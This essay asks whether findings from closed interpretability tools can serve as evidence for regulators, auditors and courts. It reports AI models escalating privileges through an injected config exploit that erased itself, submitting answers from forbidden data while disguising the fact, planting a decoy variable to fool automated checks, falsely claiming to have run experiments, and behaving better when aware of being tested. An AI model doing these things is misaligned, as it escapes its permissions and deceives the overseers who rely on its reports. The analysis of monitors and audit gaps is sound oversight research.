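# Should proprietary interpretability tools be trusted as evidence in AI oversight?

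## What are proprietary interpretability tools, and where do they serve as safety evidence?

An interpretability tool is software that analyses the numbers inside an AI model to find out what the model represents or how it reaches an output. Such tools began as research instruments, but AI developers now also cite their findings in system cards, the reports they publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests. Many of the tools are proprietary, or closed, which means that people outside the company cannot inspect them or run them freely. A regulator or independent auditor checking a developer's safety claims may therefore be unable to repeat a finding, even if it is correct and important.

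A good example is Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a language model that Anthropic offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. The card has about thirty pages of white-box analysis. White-box access means access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that define it) and internal computations, as well as its inputs and outputs.

In internal testing, earlier versions of the model had on rare occasions broken a rule and then hidden it. In one episode, the model lacked permission to edit certain files, so it found a way to inject code into a configuration file that would run with privileges it was not supposed to have. It designed the exploit to disable itself afterwards. In another, the model was not allowed to read database records that held the answer to its task, but an overly broad search turned up the answer by accident. The model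 submitted that number anyway and widened the confidence interval around it, reasoning that the interval should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

Anthropic used its tools to settle questions the transcripts left open. While the model ran its clean-up commands in the first episode, an internal signal that researchers had labelled "strategic manipulation" became active. A second model, trained to translate the first model's internal numbers into text, produced the description "cleanup to avoid detection" for that step. In the database episode, no worrying signal was active when the model wrote the broad search, which suggested a real accident, but signals associated with cheating became active once the answer appeared. Anthropic concluded that these versions of the model were aware that their actions were deceptive, even where the written reasoning was ambiguous.

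Anthropic still reached a reassuring overall verdict in the card. It found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals and was fairly confident that the model had been taking bad shortcuts towards the user's task. White-box evidence helped support this verdict. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so Anthropic used its tools to estimate how often Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test. It estimated that this happened in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. Anthropic judged this low enough, together with its other evidence, to say that it understood the model's edge-case behaviour reasonably well.

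That number is less reliable than it looks. The tool's readings point to test awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6% of single conversational turns. They point to unspoken awareness in about 29% of separate conversations and in a majority of full investigations, though Anthropic suspects that talk about testing late in some investigations inflates the last figure. These readings agreed only weakly with those of another tool built to detect the same thing. But the tool does not flag test awareness everywhere. When Anthropic ran the check on 465 transcripts of ordinary internal coding work, it flagged seven of about 2,700 turns.

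### What the tools read

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. For each token, every layer of the model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. Anthropic often reads the activations at the colon after the word "Assistant" in a transcript, just before the model's reply begins, because the model tends to store information about the upcoming reply there. Raw activations mean nothing to a human reader, and interpretability tools differ in how they turn them into statements.

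A probe is a small classifier trained to detect one property from activations. Anthropic built one for test awareness out of pairs of prompts, where one prompt framed a situation as a test and its partner described the same situation without that framing. The probe is the difference between the two average activations, and a new activation *h* gets a score:

*w* = mean(*h* on test prompts) − mean(*h* on other prompts), score = *w* · *h*

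Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If test prompts average (3, 1) and the others average (1, 1), then *w* is (2, 0). A new activation of (2.5, 4) scores 5, while the midpoint between the two averages scores 4, so the new activation falls on the "test" side. A result like this can show that the activation contains information about testing, but not that the model uses it. It also cannot rule out that the probe is detecting some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as the word "test" itself. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that probing research between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in activations. They add that researchers still need to think carefully about what follows from its presence.

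With a probe, the researcher decides beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns its own large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction, and each *f* is the strength of its direction. On any given token, nearly every *f* is zero. The entries are called features. Training doesn't specify what they mean, so people or other models label each feature by looking at the texts on which it is most active. For example, the "strategic manipulation" feature became active while Mythos Preview searched a file system for files about how its task would be scored, and this is how Anthropic noticed the episode.

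A feature's label is an interpretation, and it can mislead. A feature may become active because the model is reading about a concept or writing fiction about it, and Anthropic had to filter out such cases. In another episode, a feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model emptied files it had been asked to delete. A bug had left the model without a deletion tool, and emptying the files was a valid way to complete the task, not the much worse act that the label alone would suggest.

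A circuit is a subset of a model's components said to produce a given behaviour. The standard small example, which Barez and colleagues also use as a case study, is the induction head. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and later repeats "Ada". An early component has tagged each word with the word before it, so "Lovelace" carries the tag "after Ada". When the model reaches the second "Ada", a later component finds that tag and copies "Lovelace" as the prediction. This account describes each step, and researchers can test it by disabling one. But it covers one narrow behaviour, and other components may contribute to the same result. Anthropic suggested, as an interpretation of its experiments, that a "guilt/refusal circuit" lay behind some of Mythos Preview's refusals, but it did not provide a map of the components involved.

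### What an outsider can check

Closed tools come in several arrangements, and they leave an outsider with different things to check.

Anthropic ran an internal tool on its own closed model, Mythos Preview. Outsiders had neither the SAE nor the weights, but they could read the excerpts Anthropic chose to publish and judge whether the labels fitted the transcripts. Outsiders with access to such a model can also test its behaviour, as METR, an independent evaluator, did with the later Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) had ten business days of API access, which let it send the model inputs and see its outputs and reasoning. Anthropic also supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member, and it could edit METR's summary before METR signed off on it. For Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, METR (2026) again worked from API access and some information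 from Anthropic. METR was assessing how well the models do AI research, so the white-box findings were outside its task. It could not have reproduced them with this access anyway, because an ordinary API does not expose activations.

A separate company may instead sell the tool. Goodfire's first platform, Ember, gave customers a programming interface to features inside openly available models. According to the product page for its current platform, Silico, *Build AI models the way you write software*, the platform can decompose a customer's model into interpretable features, run a "health check" on its internal representations, trace failures to their source and help change the model's behaviour. An AI agent that Goodfire calls a "model neuroscientist" plans and runs the experiments. Silico is intended for companies that train or fine-tune models, which must request access.

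Goodfire's page on Silico presents it as a tool for building models and gives no error rates. Customers can check its output against what they already know about their own models. If Goodfire granted access, an auditor could in principle go further and test whether Silico finds a known fault in a model. But if a customer cited a Silico result in a safety report, readers who wanted to check it would need access to the tool from Goodfire and to the model from the customer.

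A developer can also publish its method while keeping the model closed. In the April card, Anthropic promised to describe later how it trained its text-translating tool. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) did so in May in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, and released training code and trained versions of the tool for popular open models. Anyone can now study how the method works on those models and how often it makes errors. But nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the paper's case studies from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, because they require Claude's activations. An outsider who relies on those case studies has to assume that the method is about as accurate on Claude as on the open models, which also needs evidence.

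### How the evidence has developed

White-box findings have become a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, though their form has changed a lot. For Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested and found modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. For Claude Opus 4.7, released the same month, the same kind of experiment produced a larger rise in deceptive behaviour than in prior models. According to the technology site All Things How, Anthropic had not fully resolved this finding before release. In June, Anthropic reported that interpretability analyses of Claude Mythos 5 indicated the model was aware of transgressing while it acted recklessly, much as they had for Mythos Preview.

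By the summer, an AI investigator was doing much of the work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a pipeline that Anthropic had also used for Claude Opus 5 in July. A Claude-based agent reviews a transcript using a natural language autoencoder, a pair of models in which one turns an activation into text and the other rebuilds the activation from that text. The agent looks for places where the autoencoder's text differs from what the model wrote in the transcript. Claude then groups the findings, and humans review the groups.

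In one case, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and said its second version "wins decisively" in its runs, though it had no way to run anything. The readings at those words included the phrase "inventing a narrative of having run the experiment".

The white-box section of this card takes up about four pages. Anthropic places it under the reliability of the alignment assessment, as a check on the behavioural tests. Anthropic lists ten patterns, including awareness of fabrication and awareness of wrongdoing, and concludes that none indicates a significant misalignment concern. The section gives no rates for these patterns, and the sample could hardly have supplied any, because it consisted of transcripts that behavioural monitoring had already flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model. Such transcripts can help explain known misbehaviour, but they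 are poorly suited to finding a hidden motive that has not yet affected behaviour, which is where white-box tools have the most to add.

The contents list in Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) indicates that the November card for Claude Mythos 5.2 keeps a white-box section. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge model scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect test awareness to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. (The 29% for Mythos Preview is not comparable, because that measure counted awareness whether or not it shaped a choice.) cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate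 of the direction or size of the awareness's effect on behaviour. This is a fair complaint, because readers mostly want to know whether the model would have behaved worse without the awareness.

Outsiders can investigate part of that question without access to the model's internals. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, in an environment that tempts models to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. Adding one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The work covers one environment and took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. However, it is consistent with Anthropic's internal readings, and anyone with API access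 can rerun it.

Comparable evidence from the other leading developers is harder to find. OpenAI uses classifiers that read activations as a live safeguard for two of its GPT-5.6 models, Sol and Terra, with a focus on sensitive domains. The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the next generation, discusses "verbalized metagaming", meaning reasoning about grading that the model writes in its chain of thought. The trade outlet Forkast describes a shift towards monitoring only the model's actions as its internal reasoning becomes more opaque. It also reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, found test awareness in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort. This figure may not measure the same thing as Anthropic's similar figure of 43%, which comes from a different test.

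OpenAI's cards are also shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz called one from earlier in 2026 "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, he complained in 2025 that Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 3 Pro described tests without giving their results. That criticism does not cover later Gemini models.

### What a finding can show

A developer may cite a white-box finding to show that a fault is present, that a fault is absent, that a behaviour has a particular cause, or that a monitor works. Each claim needs different evidence, so a tool that is good enough for one can be nearly useless for another.

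One well-documented case is enough to show that a fault is present. In one training episode, Mythos Preview was instructed to avoid macros but used them anyway, and it defined an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of its script. The text-translating tool's output described this as a trick to hide intent from automated checks. Even a reader who distrusts the tool can see most of the problem in the script. When the transcript offers less support, the conclusion depends more on the tool, and Anthropic warns that this tool may make up details. Anthropic considers a concept solidly supported when it recurs consistently, especially across several tokens.

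Showing that a model's internal state causes a behaviour requires an intervention. Anthropic took real transcripts, cut them off just before a destructive action and let the model continue many times while researchers added a chosen direction to its activations, a technique called steering. Directions for emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive actions more frequent, while directions for frustration and paranoia made them rarer, apparently because the model stopped to deliberate more. These effects would be hard to guess from the labels. Similarly, strongly amplifying a feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to keep searching for credentials, because it refused more often. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not test whether hidden awareness of a grader affected the model's output in the macro case, so that causal question remains open.

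To show that a monitor works, a developer must know what share of bad episodes it catches and how often it flags harmless ones. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged sampled transcripts in which a worrying feature reached the top 1% of a reference set, then sorted them and reviewed the most concerning groups by hand. The published examples show that the monitor catches some real problems, but not how many it misses. The same question applies to OpenAI's activation classifiers.

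The absence of a fault is the hardest thing to show, partly because the tool may be unable to detect the fault. In another training episode, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite an instruction not to modify test files. The text-translating tool indicated thoughts about a grader on roughly 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for grader awareness. Anthropic trusted the text readings and suspected that its SAE was too small to have learned the feature. If that is right, an auditor with only the SAE would have found no sign of grader awareness and might have issued a false clearance, a report that nothing is wrong when something is.

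Detection is even harder when the behaviour is rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. A reviewer would need about three million randomly drawn transcripts to have a 95% chance of finding a one-in-a-million behaviour at least once with a tool that never misses, and about six million with a tool that catches half the cases. The sample also has to resemble real use. Anthropic ran a 24-hour alignment review before it released Mythos Preview to its own staff. The review found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals and recommended going ahead, but the most concerning behaviours were found only afterwards, in monitored internal use. OpenAI writes in the GPT-6 Astra change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

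### Admitting a finding and weighing it

Lawyers distinguish the admissibility of evidence, which is whether a decision-maker may consider it at all, from its weight, which is how much it should affect the decision once admitted. Someone who says that a regulator should not trust closed interpretability tools may mean that the regulator should refuse to consider their findings, or only that it should discount them. The difference matters in practice because a rule that excluded every result from a closed tool would have excluded Anthropic's readings of the cover-ups, which were evidence against the company's own model.

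A regulator can decide once whether to admit evidence from a tool, but has to decide how much weight to give that evidence for each claim. For example, a regulator could reasonably admit both of Anthropic's main findings on Mythos Preview. It could then give real weight to the report that the model hid what it had done, because the transcripts support it, and far less to the white-box evidence that the model has no hidden goals.

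## What evidence do AI laws and audits accept today?

AI rules in Europe and the United States mostly require developers to document how they tested a system and what they found. The rules contain very little about the software used to produce those findings. Developers can therefore include results from closed interpretability tools in most of the documents that regulators read, and regulators must decide how much weight to give those results with little legal guidance.

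### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and for general-purpose models, such as the ones behind Claude and ChatGPT.

Providers of high-risk systems must write technical documentation, and Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists what it must contain. Point 2(b) covers the system's general logic, its main design choices, what it optimises for and "the relevance of the different parameters". Point 2(e) covers human oversight, including technical measures that help users interpret the system's outputs. A provider could include an interpretability finding under either point, but could also write a few paragraphs about how it designed the system, because neither point specifies a method of analysis or a minimum accuracy for one. The Act requires providers to declare the accuracy of the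 high-risk system itself, but not of tools used to explain it.

Article 14 has a similar gap. It requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output but sets no threshold for how faithful an explanation must be (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*). Under a permissive reading, a picture of which words the model attended to could satisfy the requirement, even if it revealed little about what the model computed.

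Providers of most high-risk systems check their own compliance. National authorities can demand the documentation afterwards, but they can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have failed to settle the matter. If a bank refuses someone a loan based on a high-risk system's output, for example, Article 86 lets that person ask the bank for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. It doesn't give them the right to examine the tool that produced the explanation.

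Most of these duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most of the high-risk rules now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for systems that are safety components of products such as medical devices. Smaller firms are allowed to write simpler documentation. The delay covers only Chapter III, which does not include Article 86. But Article 86 depends on Chapter III to define which systems are high-risk, so it may have little practical force before December 2027.

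The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models matter more for the evidence in system cards, and they already apply. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which is the closest the Act comes to setting a standard for the tools themselves. This requirement is hard to apply to interpretability because the field has few established methods to standardise. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods even for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control.

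The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request documents and other information it needs to assess compliance. If that is not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since August 2026. The July amendment extended the Office's supervision to some systems that providers build on their own models. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*.

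The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is more specific. It is voluntary, but providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories to its safety chapter commit to evaluations with internal validity (the result is right for the test setting), external validity (the result carries over to other settings) and reproducibility. They also commit to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model, which can include activations, and to using independent outside evaluators. Outside evaluators are not required if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the provider searches and finds nobody qualified. An interpretability finding that a developer submits as part of an evaluation should meet the same three requirements. The Code contains no maximum error rate and no procedure for reproducing a result from a tool that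 only the developer holds.

### State laws and the White House Accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also write and publish a summary of their risk assessments that says how far outside evaluators took part. The state can seek penalties for false or misleading statements, but the law doesn't give independent auditors a right to inspect the model or the tools. A developer may redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required third-party determinations of safety. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept that bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped the means of verifying them.

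SB 53's incident-reporting rule could make white-box findings quite important. Developers must report critical safety incidents. These include cases where a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic's readings from Mythos Preview involved this kind of deception, although the episodes may well have fallen short of the risk threshold.

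New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on disclosure by the developer. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026). Those auditors will have to decide how to treat findings from tools they did not build.

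At the federal level there is only a voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should have internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, and an internal team that checks that the controls operate as intended. An independent external auditor or evaluator should assess whether the controls work, and a committee of independent directors should receive the reports. The Accord creates no legal duty, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) calls its reference to future laws or regulations vague.

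The companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that they will also announce by then how they will implement the controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the standards they might audit against. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

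The Accord includes a question for the auditor about controls, which could be useful for evaluating interpretability tools. If a company uses a classifier on activations to catch dangerous requests, that classifier is a control, and the auditor would need to know its miss rate. But the Accord does not require the company to supply the tool, the model or the test cases needed to measure that rate.

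### "Sufficient and appropriate" evidence

Financial auditors have long faced a version of this problem, because much of what they examine comes from the company they are auditing. International auditing standards require them to have "sufficient appropriate" evidence before they reach a conclusion, meaning enough evidence that is reliable and relevant to the claim. Quantity and quality are linked, but a large amount of poor evidence may still not be enough.

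The standards allow auditors to use information that the company produced, provided they evaluate whether it is reliable enough for the purpose. Where necessary, they must get evidence that it is accurate and complete, and check that it is precise enough. For example, if a company's software produces a list of unpaid invoices, the auditor can test its accuracy by tracing entries back to the actual invoices, and its completeness by picking unpaid invoices from the files and checking that they appear on the list. The auditor may also test the company's controls over the software, such as limits on who can change it. These tests do not necessarily require the source code.

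Some of this carries over to interpretability. To test completeness, an auditor could draw transcripts at random, whereas the white-box section of Anthropic's September system card used transcripts that monitoring had already flagged. Accuracy is harder to test because there is usually no independent record of what a feature labelled "strategic manipulation" represents, whereas an auditor can check a list of invoices against the invoices themselves. The nearest substitute is to run the tool on a model in which someone has planted a known fault.

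The standards also cover work by the company's own experts, which would include a developer's interpretability team. Depending on how much the work matters, the auditor has to evaluate the experts' competence and objectivity, understand what they did and judge whether it is appropriate as evidence. A closed tool could pass if the developer explained it to the auditor in confidence. If the developer refused to explain it, the auditor would struggle to justify relying on it for an important claim.

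Accountants must follow these standards, but AI evaluators only have to if a law or contract adopts them. Even adopting them may not be enough. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) cites early critiques of audits under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. According to these critiques, a formal audit report can still be weak when nobody has specified the criteria or what counts as relevant evidence.

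### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that audits should state how much confidence their conclusions deserve, and proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system's properties. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation, including its internal use of models and how it makes safety decisions. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

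Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which they call the peak of current practice, as the baseline for frontier AI. They set AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies, with more access to non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

Although the levels describe audits rather than tools, they have implications for closed tools. An auditor who accepts a developer's own reading of its features is relying on the developer, and would have to report a level that reflects this to be honest. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own metrics and criteria, which is hard to do with a tool that only the developer may run. Confidentiality need not prevent this. They suggest, for example, that part of the audit team could see sensitive material on site under a strict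 nondisclosure agreement, and that the public could get a redacted report.

They also propose that audit findings carry explicit conditions and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. This would suit interpretability well because a sparse autoencoder trained on one version of a model may label the next version's activations badly. A finding should therefore name the model version the tool was tested on.

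However, a single level for a whole audit can hide a weak part. A company might earn AAL-2 for an audit that reviewed security and interviewed staff thoroughly, even if one claim about hidden goals depended entirely on a closed tool. Readers would need to know the basis for that claim as well as the overall level.

### Claims that need more access than auditors have

Seth and Sankarapu argue that laws now call for evidence of properties such as the absence of hidden objectives, while outside evaluators can mostly test only behaviour. If a model conceals a hidden objective during testing and behaves exactly like a model without one, an evaluator cannot tell from the results which is which, however many tests they run.

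They define an "audit gap" by placing two quantities on the same scale of access. The scale runs from behaviour, through documentation and partial access to internals, to full white-box access and finally evaluators embedded by a state. For each law or code *i*, *A*ᵢ is the access that its accepted evidence implicitly assumes, and *V*ᵢ is the access that independent evaluators can routinely get. There is a gap when

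*V*ᵢ < *A*ᵢ

They rate a gap amber if known arrangements for controlled access could close it, and red if closing it takes access that evaluators do not have at scale. They analyse seven of their inventory's 21 entries in detail, and each of the seven has a gap in at least one of its claims. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing framework, does best because many of its claims are narrow enough to test through behaviour. They rate the EU's Article 55 amber and SB 53 red.

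The red rating for SB 53 is debatable. The paper's table lists behaviour and documentation as the evidence the law accepts, but a diagram shows the law implicitly requiring at least partial access to internals. The rating seems to depend on the diagram's reading of the law. A developer could reply that SB 53 requires it to disclose its assessments, not to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu accept that a company may comply with a law while its underlying claim remains hard to verify, and they say they are measuring only that difficulty. Their argument is therefore strongest as a warning to people who read a compliant document as proof of safety.

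They propose that legal texts limit the weight given to behavioural evidence and that outside evaluators get enough access to use probes, compare a model before and after training, and do activation patching (copying activations from one run of a model into another to see what changes). They cite a study in which probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. That result required weights, activations and separate test data, which outside evaluators do not have under current rules. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also calls current outside access insufficient and argues that outside evaluators should have the same access as an employee.

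This argument supports white-box evidence but gives little support to closed tools. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party cannot reproducibly check it under comparable conditions. A finding from a developer's closed tool on its own closed model is fragile by that definition. It may be true, and even the best evidence available, but it leaves the audit gap open until somebody else can run the analysis. Seth and Sankarapu also say that interpretability is not yet mature enough to close the gap by itself.

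### Why access is not enough

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) notes that key AI companies have committed to letting outside evaluators into their operations, and asks how to ensure that the results are useful. Access does not guarantee useful evidence. An auditor might spend a month with a model's weights and the developer's tool, run the tool on examples the developer chose, copy its labels into a report, and still learn almost nothing about whether the labels were right.

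Yoo tested something close to this using 60 passages from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies. A small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, acted as the auditor and wrote reports on the passages, citing evidence for its claims. For each passage, Yoo changed only the package of evidence, across ten conditions, for 600 reports in total.

Some packages contained notes on the passage itself. Others contained internal evidence from a second small model, Gemma 2 2B: labels of SAE features, summaries of the words its middle layers tended to predict, the effects of steering, and short descriptions of its activations. Human reviewers wrote reference answers before they saw any reports, then scored 240 of the reports from 1 to 5.

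| Evidence given along with the passage | Correctness | Grounding in the passage | Usefulness | Misuse of evidence (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes on the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| Internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Both | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |

Reports based on internal evidence alone looked better documented, with about ten citations each compared with about four for reports based on notes alone, but they were less useful and much less grounded in the text. Reports that used both scored highest on usefulness, though they still misused evidence more than reports based on notes alone in all 60 cases. Yoo is cautious about the gain in usefulness because the combined package was also far larger, with about 23 items compared with three.

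The most worrying result came from a control condition in which Yoo gave the auditor internal evidence from the wrong case. The auditor still made nearly ten citations per report. It cited 96% of the SAE entries available to it, compared with 93% when the entries came from the right case. Reviewers gave 39 of the 60 reports at least 4 for correctness and at least 4 for misuse of evidence, and only three of those 39 warned that the evidence was weak. The auditor could get the answer from the passage and then cite irrelevant findings to support it.

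Yoo also used activation patching to look for the parts of Gemma that caused its answers about the passages. For answers about how binding a rule was, Yoo found a modest effect at two layers, but it disappeared when Yoo reworded the prompt. For answers about who held authority under a rule, no part of the model passed the test. The reports still drew freely on the broader SAE labels, which were easier to read.

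These were small models, and the passages already contained the answers, so the internal evidence could add little. It could matter far more in an audit for hidden objectives, and a human auditor might notice a mismatch that Qwen missed. But regulators could easily copy the control by giving an auditor some findings from the wrong model or transcript and checking whether the report changes. If it doesn't, the findings did not influence the report.

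### What the texts leave undecided

It is unclear whether a right to examine a model includes the tool that the developer used on it. The AI Office can request access to the model. It could probably also request a tool's test results as information needed to assess compliance, but the Act does not mention the developer's trained SAE or probe. Without the developer's tool, an evaluator would have to build another one and might get a different answer for reasons unrelated to the model.

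Tools from vendors raise a further problem because the main duties fall on the AI's provider. A provider that cites a result from a platform such as Goodfire's Silico may not be free to hand over the software. The AI Act requires suppliers of tools "used or integrated in" a high-risk system to agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. However, this rule may not cover software that only analyses the system, and it protects the supplier's trade secrets.

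California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, but neither it nor the EU AI Act settles whether to discount a safety claim whose supporting method is secret. Neither law expressly requires developers to publish their interpretability tools' error rates. Taylor, who established the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, calls for public, standardised testing tools in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026). Such tools would reduce the need to trust private ones, but no law discussed here requires developers to use them exclusively.

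The hardest case may be a closed tool that indicates a problem with its developer's model. Suppose a developer's probe indicates that a model deceived its monitors, but the transcript doesn't confirm it. SB 53 requires a report if the deception happened and materially raised catastrophic risk, but it has no rule on whether an unconfirmed probe reading is enough to establish that. A developer that doubts its tool could decide not to report, and outsiders could not check whether the doubt was reasonable.

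## How have courts treated closed forensic software?

AI laws contain little guidance on findings from closed tools, but American courts have faced a similar problem for years. Prosecutors first used TrueAllele, a closed program that interprets DNA, at a criminal trial in 2009. Several courts have since admitted results from such programs without letting the defendant see the code, usually because published tests indicated that the programs worked. But a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to the code.

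### The tests for expert evidence

In a US jury trial, the judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert's evidence, and the jury decides how much to believe it. Most judges use either the Frye test or the Daubert standard to make the first decision.

The Frye test dates from 1923, when a federal appeals court refused to admit the results of an early lie detector because the method had not gained general acceptance in its field. Courts in New York still apply this test to new scientific methods. The judge only has to decide whether the relevant scientists accept a method, not whether it is sound, so the ruling depends heavily on who counts as a relevant scientist.

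The Daubert standard comes from a 1993 Supreme Court decision and applies in federal courts and most states. The judge assesses whether the method is scientifically valid and whether it suits the facts of the case. The Court suggested five factors: whether anyone has tested the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and how widely scientists accept it. No single factor is decisive, so a new method with good test results can pass before most of the field has adopted it.

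Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party offering an expert to show that the expert's knowledge will help the jury, that the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable principles and methods, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Since a 2023 amendment, the rule has stated that the party must show each of these to be more likely than not. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that many courts had been leaving the requirements to the jury, as questions of how much weight to give the testimony.

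Suppose a laboratory has tested its software only on DNA from up to three people, and the sample in a case contains DNA from five. A judge who treats this as a question of weight will admit the result and let the defence raise the problem in cross-examination. Under the amended rule, the judge must first be persuaded that the software works reliably on samples from five people. This difference matters especially for closed software, because an opponent who knows little about a program has few ways to challenge it once the jury has heard the result.

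### What the DNA programs calculate

When several people have touched an object, a DNA test produces overlapping peaks that are hard to assign to anyone. If the sample is small, some people's genetic markers may fail to appear, while others may appear through contamination. Human analysts traditionally ignored peaks below a threshold. Probabilistic genotyping programs, such as TrueAllele and its competitor STRmix, model these effects and work out how well different combinations of genetic profiles would explain the data. They then report a likelihood ratio:

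LR = P(data | the suspect contributed) / P(data | an unrelated person contributed instead)

If the peaks at one place on the genome are ten times as probable with the suspect's DNA in the sample as without it, the ratio there is 10. Ratios from independent places multiply, so ten such places would give a ratio of ten billion. The ratio compares how probable the data are under each explanation, but courts often describe it as the odds that the suspect contributed.

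The choice of method can change the result enormously. In one New York case, the state laboratory could use data from only four of 15 places on the genome for a sample from a shirt collar. Its statistic for an unrelated contributor was 1 in 1,088. TrueAllele used all the data from the same sample and reported a ratio of 170 quintillion. The two figures measure slightly different things, but a jury would probably find the second far more convincing.

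Defendants wanted the source code because the published equations leave many choices open and cannot show whether a program implements them correctly. Nathaniel Adams, a defence expert who had reviewed the code of two other DNA programs, described TrueAllele as a hierarchy of models with dozens or hundreds of parameters, each affecting the program's behaviour. Mark Perlin, who founded TrueAllele's vendor, Cybergenetics, argued that the software should be judged by whether it gave reliable answers, which people could test without reading the code.

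### Courts that relied on validation studies

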